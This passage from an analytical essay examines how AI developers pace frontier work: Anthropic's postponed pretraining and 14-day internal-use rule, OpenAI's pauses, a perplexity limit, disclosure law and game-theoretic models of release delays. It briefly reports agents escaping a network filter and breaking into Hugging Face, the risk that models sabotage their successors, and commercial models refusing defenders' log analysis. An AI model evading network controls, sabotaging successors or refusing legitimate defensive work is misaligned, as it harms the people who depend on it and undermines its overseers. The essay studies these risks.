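Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If everything after pretraining takes as long as planned, the next model will arrive at least six weeks later than it otherwise would. But Anthropic can make its existing models more capable in the meantime. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pretraining results with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the article. The later stages of training must have produced most of that gain,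 and they can continue while pretraining is postponed.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

The 14-day rule has a different aim. Amodei wants to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors without human oversight. He believes models can't yet do this but may be able to soon. The rule bars capabilities research with a new model but allows alignment, security and other safety work.

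Fourteen days is much longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. However, under Anthropic's commitment the period starts "after training", and the company's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview in February. If researchers can use a snapshot for capabilities work before training ends, the rule might delay them very little. The wording quoted from the essay doesn't make clear whether they can.

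Amodei proposed a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, and compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period over time.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

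Suppose a new model would let researchers work at twice their unaided speed, and its predecessor lets them work at 1.8 times that speed. In a 60-day wait for the new model, they do 108 days' worth of unaided work instead of 120. Once they have the new model, they make up the missing 12 days' worth in six days, so the wait sets them back six days. If the predecessor only let them work at 1.2 times their unaided speed, the delay would be 24 days. The wait therefore slows research most when a new model is much better than the last one, which is also when the company has the most reason to test it before release.

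Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay development by that much. Their figures depend on one forecasting model, so the exact number of days deserves little confidence, but their explanation for the small effect is convincing. Häggström reaches a similar conclusion by imagining six more generations of Claude before AI becomes dangerously capable. Even if each 14-day wait stopped all progress, the total delay would be only 84 days.

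The calculation is a weaker objection to waiting if the main purpose is to give staff time to test the model. If researchers immediately used a model with a hidden fault to work on its successor's training code, the model could pass on the fault or sabotage the successor. Two weeks of testing might catch the problem, even if the wait barely delayed superintelligence.

### What outsiders can check

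Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. It also decides when its security is good enough to end the delay.

Tech Trenches itself supplies the one piece of supporting evidence. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, 35 days before the essay, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus makes it unlikely that Amodei invented the delay for the essay, but it doesn't confirm the exact dates.

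A second complaint is that, under the 14-day rule, Anthropic decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. Many projects are both. For instance, OpenAI lists better reward models among its alignment techniques. A reward model scores what an AI does during training, and one that is harder to cheat should make the AI more honest and may also make it more capable. A company that wanted to use its newest model on such a project could call the project alignment work.

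Embedded evaluators could partly address both complaints. METR's staff at Anthropic have roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, so they may be able to see when a training run starts and what researchers use a new model for. They would still need a definition to apply to borderline projects. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that evaluators have as much access in practice as the companies promised. Until an evaluator publishes a finding on the 14-day rule, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

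### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some training months before Anthropic announced its delay. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining workloads one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

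OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August. Smaller runs continued in the meantime under stricter controls, and a few experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, so capabilities work was probably delayed longest.

OpenAI says these measures slowed development. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In *Path to Astra*, it added that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not say by how much. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". OpenAI has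 an interest in appearing careful, but by admitting to research delays it also reveals to rivals that it has lost time.

In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Models can't run experiments or edit code on their own without tools, so the pause kept researchers from using them for that work as well as stopping training. It was likely to slow development more per day than either the August pause or Anthropic's postponed pretraining.

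OpenAI set no end date for the September pause and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By 22 November, it had published pretraining results for an internal model newer than GPT-6.2 Astra. Either it had resumed training by then or it had finished pretraining that model before the pause.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
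| Reason given | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Further incidents involving agents | Higher standard of safety, no incident |
| Main work affected | Reinforcement learning | Training, evaluation and tool use | Pretraining |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | No fixed length | At least six weeks |
| Condition for resuming | New security and safety requirements | Additional safeguards | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

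OpenAI's August pause stopped work already planned or under way, whereas Anthropic changed the start date of work that had not begun. OpenAI's pause was therefore more disruptive for its length. But it lasted only two weeks, and the new requirements that every later run has to meet may have a longer effect.

### A shared limit on pretraining

Each of these pauses ended, or will end, once the company itself decided it was satisfied. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit that several companies would share. The limit would be based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen.

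Researchers usually report its logarithm:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A lower L means better predictions. On a dataset from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent.

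Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at values of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He suggested that companies agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for monitoring a model's chain of thought. He also wants shared rules for testing such models in place by the time anyone, including a developer's own staff, first uses them.

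There may not be much time to agree. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one. The data cover only 13 models, too few to show a two-week pause.

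OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that there is little held-out data.

The more serious problem is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, as Pachocki acknowledges. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, reported by IT之家, show how much this omission matters.

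| Model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the number, and that a limit on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or develop unintended aims.

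Comparing companies is hard too, because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a wait before developers use frontier models internally to build successors. This seems better than a single number, though companies would find it harder to agree on a combined threshold and easier to dispute whether they had crossed it.

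The proposal's advantage over any gate on release is that it applies to a model even if the developer never sells it. Amodei's essay has a similar idea. Johnson reported that Amodei would support blocking training and deployment when safeguards fall behind, and that he suggested the government's testing center could decide when this is necessary.

### What developers must disclose about internal use

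The charts in Kaplan's article also gave outsiders a rare look at three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic was therefore still making better models around the time it paused general releases. No law required it to publish these results.

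California's SB 53 goes furthest in regulating companies' internal use of their models. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Those summaries aren't public. The law requires transparency reports only when a model is released, so a model kept inside the company doesn't need one.

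The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than this, in many cases far less. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, and McCandlish may have counted differently. If he used the same method, some of the most capable models in the world fall outside the definition, and the duties that depend on it don't apply to them.

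In Europe, most of the AI Act's duties for developers apply once they place a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. Signatories to the code of practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's development, but a model that a company never intends to sell may fall outside both the Act's duties and the code. The US executive order has a similar gap because its period of government access depends on a planned release.

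Company policies partly fill this gap. Anthropic, for example, has promised to publish an analysis once it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Scripps News reported that Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments for internal models as well.

Mowshowitz supports such a law but worries that a company could comply only on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and argues that companies may give regulators one document and follow another. Independent audits would help if the auditors could see how the company really works.

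Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would be more useful than another system card for judging whether holding back a release slows development, particularly if they included the dates when staff first used each model and when the model first worked on its successor. Officials could receive the dates in confidence, as California already does with its summaries, so that competitors wouldn't learn a company's release plans.

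## When is a delay worth its cost?

Another week of delay is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the benefits it postpones. While a developer waits, it loses revenue, and customers go without a tool that could help them write software or defend their networks. But the wait may stop attackers from misusing the model, or give staff time to catch a dangerous fault.

A delay can permanently reduce the benefits of a release. Since early 2024, the typical leading model has led Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a company that waits a week may lose a seventh of its time in the lead. Customers usually lose less, because they can buy a model nearly as good from a rival.

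### What waiting can achieve

A delay can prevent harm by giving the developer time to learn more about the model or finish its safeguards, or by letting defenders use the model to fix weaknesses before attackers have it.

Each extra week of testing tends to prevent less harm than the one before. To take invented numbers, suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would cause $1 billion of harm, and a week of testing finds the fault 60 per cent of the time if it exists. If the developer can repair the fault cheaply, the first week prevents $30 million of expected harm. If that week's tests find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2 per cent, and a second week prevents only about $12 million. If each week of delay costs $20 million, the developer should test for one week and then release.

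Testing is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. The extra evaluations that OpenAI ran before rating GPT-6 Astra Critical were valuable if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model with weaker protections, but much less so if it was going to treat Astra as Critical anyway.

For safeguards, by contrast, a developer has to weigh the whole delay rather than each week separately, because a half-finished classifier may protect almost nobody. Suppose a classifier takes six weeks to build and would prevent $200 million of harm, and each week of delay again costs $20 million. The first week alone prevents no harm, so a developer that judged one week at a time would release immediately. But the full six weeks cost $120 million and prevent $200 million of harm, so the developer should wait.

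A developer can end up in a long delay even if each decision to wait is sound. For example, it might delay a release for six weeks, at $20 million a week, to finish a classifier worth $200 million. If its engineers then say they need another five weeks, the developer should still wait, because those weeks cost $100 million and the classifier is still worth $200 million. The total cost is then $220 million, more than the classifier is worth.

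A delay helps defenders outside the company only if they can use the model during that time to find flaws in their software. Mozilla had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

### A race over software flaws

The Firefox figures appear in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which uses game theory to calculate how long defenders should have a model to themselves. Software security already has a similar custom. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and typically waits 90 days before publishing it, to give the vendor time to write a patch. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI undermines this custom, because attackers can now find the same flaw themselves. Attackers can also work out how to exploit a flaw from its patch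 within hours, which used to take days or weeks.

The model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. The developer moves first, and then a defender and an attacker compete over one to three software flaws.

1. The developer chooses a window, the number of weekly rounds in which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. It can also release the model to both immediately or withhold it from both for the whole game, which lasts 48 rounds.
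2. In each round, the defender takes one step on one flaw. It has to find the flaw, write a patch, test the patch and ship it.
3. The attacker also takes one step per round. It has to find the flaw and write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can work from the patch instead.
4. Each of these steps succeeds with a probability that depends on which model the player has, except shipping, which always succeeds.
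5. An attacker with a working exploit can use it in every later round. Each use does one unit of damage, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch. That share grows steadily and reaches 100 per cent after nine weeks.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game by starting from the last round and working backwards to find each side's best play. They then choose the window that gives the developer the highest payoff:

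U = u − cℓ

Here U is the developer's payoff, and u is the defender's welfare, which is negative because it counts damage and the cost of the defender's work. c is the cost of withholding the model for one round, and ℓ is the number of rounds the attacker goes without the model.

Early access helps because it changes who is likely to finish first. If a step succeeds with probability p in each round, the step takes 1/p rounds on average. Adding up the rounds for each step, using Landolt and colleagues' success rates, gives these averages for a single flaw when the attacker does not work from a patch.

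| Who has which model | Attacker's time to a working exploit | Defender's time to a shipped patch | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

If Mythos Preview is withheld from everyone, the attacker is slightly ahead of the defender. Giving it to everyone speeds up both sides but doubles the attacker's lead. The defender gets ahead only if it gets access before the attacker does. Landolt and colleagues found that, across five models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, giving both sides each new model raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender's welfare almost unchanged.

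They attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete. But at the rates they use for GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch in about 35 weeks on average, while the attacker would need about 39 weeks to write an exploit. The attacker gets ahead only with later models. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of writing an exploit in a given week rises more than sixfold, while the chance of successfully testing a patch only triples. The result therefore depends heavily on those estimates.

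For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best delay before public release is 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, it improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The delay itself lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05 units per round, or 1.2 units in total, so the payoff still rises by 2.28 units overall.

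Landolt and colleagues tested how much uncertainty in the success rates matters by solving a one-flaw version for 150 random sets of rates. A window for the defender was best in 95 per cent of them. The median length was 12 rounds (84 days), and the middle 80 per cent ran from 9 to 15 rounds (63 to 105 days). This range applies to one flaw, so it isn't a margin of error around the 168 days.

Anthropic left 63 days between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5, which is at the bottom of the one-flaw range and far below the two-flaw result. However, the attacker in the game gets the new model's full abilities when the window ends, whereas Fable 5 came with cyber safeguards. Anthropic's window for those full abilities therefore lasted longer than 63 days.

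### Why the 168 days are uncertain

Both players in the game can see exactly how far the other has got. A real defender rarely knows which flaws an attacker has found. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption makes the defender too strong, but argue that it doesn't affect the choice to give defenders early access, because the protection comes from having the better model. That is plausible for whether to give early access at all, but less convincing for how long it should last, since a defender who has to guess which flaw is urgent might need more time.

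Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate the success rates rather than measuring them. The model answered in five roles, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, using benchmark results and system cards as evidence. Because one model played all five roles, the estimates are likely to share its mistakes, and the 150 random sets reflect only the disagreement among the roles. If GPT-5.1 consistently overestimated how quickly attackers write exploits, the test would not reveal it.

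The cost of delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which a limited window was best. If the cost were high enough, immediate release would be best. They acknowledge that their calibration does not give a precise duration.

The best window also depends heavily on the number of flaws. It doubled from 12 weeks to 24 when the number of flaws rose from one to two, and Mythos Preview found thousands. But real software has thousands of defenders working at once, so simple extrapolation isn't justified.

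The result for an older model is another reason for doubt. The median window for the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini was 25 weeks, even though GPT-5.1 estimated that o4-mini had only a 7 per cent chance of writing an exploit in a given week. Few people would want to hold back every modest improvement for half a year. The game is better evidence for letting defenders go first than for any particular length of delay.

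The most important omission is that an attacker might get a comparable model before the window ends. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Attackers might also steal a model's weights or use a rival's product.

### Whom a delay holds up

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this problem for models whose weights a developer might publish. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get a good enough substitute elsewhere. A government agency or a well-funded criminal group may have several ways to get one, while a small hospital's security staff may have none. A hold meant to stop attackers could therefore delay defenders more than attackers.

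In Commey's model, each group has a constant rate λ of obtaining a substitute, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If a model has usefulness q to a group, releasing it adds this much to the group's expected capability at that time:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline uses illustrative, not measured, rates at which groups obtain a substitute for the model: 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so releasing a model equally useful to both would help the defenders more. If the rates were 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would add about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

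Withholding a model might do little against a hostile state but still prevent many crude attacks, because opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and usually no substitute for the model. Releasing it gives them almost its full benefit. Published weights also can't be recalled, which is a further reason to wait if the developer is unsure.

Restrictions on a hosted model can delay defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Commey notes that the incident shows a company can sell a model to defenders and still fail to give them useful access, though one incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

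Commey compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving selected defenders access before publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. With the baseline numbers, giving defenders access first is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The best period of defender-only access is 1.72 years, but Commey capped it at two years and warns against reading this as a recommendation.

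The ranking changes easily with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 44 per cent, defenders first in 31 per cent, control in 18 per cent and minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These figures are not probabilities. Control's share rose to 32 per cent when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 8 per cent when the range was narrowed. The model is more useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out than for deciding what to do.

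### When a rival releases a comparable model

Early access protects defenders only if they put their protections in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In this formula, μ is the rate at which defenders finish deploying protections, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 per year, so defenders take about 21 weeks on average.

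Suppose a developer gives its new model to selected defenders and plans to withhold it from everyone else for 24 weeks. After 10 weeks, a rival releases a comparable model that attackers can use. Withholding the first model then no longer gives the defenders a head start, so τ is effectively 10 weeks instead of 24.

| Situation (invented example) | Chance that defenders are protected first |
|---|---|
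| No rival release during the 24 weeks | 58% |
| Rival releases after 10 weeks | 35% |
| Rival releases after 10 weeks, but defenders work twice as fast | 57% |
| Rival's release date unknown, six months away on average | 42% |

Helping defenders work faster almost makes up for the lost 14 weeks. A developer that expects competition might therefore do more good by paying engineers to test patches than by planning a longer delay.

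If the defenders' head start would prevent $500 million of harm, the first week of the hold is worth about $23 million, the eleventh about $12 million and the twenty-fourth about $5 million. If each week also costs $5 million, the right length without a rival is about 24 weeks. If a rival releases its model after the tenth week, the remaining 14 weeks are worth nothing as a head start and would cost another $70 million.

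The developer might still have reasons to wait. It may not have finished its own tests or safeguards, and a second dangerous model can make attacks cheaper or attract attackers the first one didn't. After the rival's release, society loses less from the delay because customers can use the rival's model in the meantime, but the developer probably loses more because those customers may not come back. The developer's reasons to end the delay can therefore grow faster than society's.

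Whether a delay is worth its cost also depends heavily on whether attackers can use the rival's model. If that model refuses dangerous requests and its safeguards are hard to bypass, attackers may not be able to use it in place of the delayed one. Publishing a model's weights also doesn't immediately make it usable by everyone. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), so a criminal with one computer gains little from the release.

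A comparable release within 24 weeks is realistic. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies, which are even closer to one another, are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. As Commey points out, this gap measures the time between releases, and a particular attacker may need more or less time to get a working substitute.

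### OpenAI's competitor clause

Since a rival's release can make a hold less useful, a company might reasonably want its policy to allow for one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to do four things if this happens:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
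- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

OpenAI presents the clause as a response to changes at the frontier. This reasoning is sound for harms that the rival's model already makes possible. If attackers can freely find software flaws with a model that lacks safeguards, OpenAI prevents less harm by making its own equally capable model refuse to help them.

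Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. One problem is that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold, when it has a commercial reason to say yes. The last condition also requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews, which gave outsiders a reason to be suspicious.

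A separate critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the required level of assurance. If that is right, the competitor clause matters less than it seems, since OpenAI could lower its standards in practice without invoking it. The clause does at least require a public announcement, but it may not remain in the framework after the rewrite that Constantin reported.

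### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the original pledge to pause and made the company's firm promises to delay depend partly on competitors.

The case for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead. If American companies are a few months apart, Anthropic could lose its place at the frontier by pausing for half a year, without delaying dangerous AI by much. The pause would also weaken Amodei's strategy of leading by example, because rivals have little reason to copy a company that has fallen behind.

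Critics reply that a promise with such a condition is easy to escape. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The objection is weaker against version 3, which doesn't require every rival to agree before Anthropic pauses. But a developer that wants to continue can nearly always cite a competitor as its reason.

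Anthropic has still accepted delays on its own since February, including the hold on Mythos-class models and the postponed pretraining that Lotz reported. These delays show that it didn't need the old pledge to wait for weeks or a few months, but not whether it would wait if that meant permanently losing its position, which is when an unconditional pledge would have mattered most.

### Waiting together

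A hold is often worth more when rivals hold too. Suppose two developers have comparable models, and each could hold its model for 24 weeks at a cost of $120 million. With the numbers from the earlier example, two holds would prevent about $289 million of expected harm for $240 million. If one developer releases immediately, the other's hold still costs $120 million but gives defenders no head start. Two companies that care about the harm might both wait if each could trust the other to wait. A company that ignores harm to outsiders would release even if its rival promised to hold.

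OpenAI made a similar argument on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies aren't at a disadvantage.

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working on a common safety framework for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek news report. Lawyers warned that coordination among the largest developers could count as restricting output, which would break US competition law. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety cooperation, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought the companies didn't need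 one. A law that required the same tests of all developers would avoid the problem. OpenAI reportedly supports one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers submit new models to independent evaluators.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, worries that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies stay ahead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Commey identifies a related problem with individual holds. A company that sells controlled access to its model earns money from the restriction whether or not it improves security, so it may restrict the model longer than is good for society. Commey suggests tying early access to concrete results, such as tested patches and protected systems. If a developer published those results during a hold, outsiders could see whether defenders were using the time.
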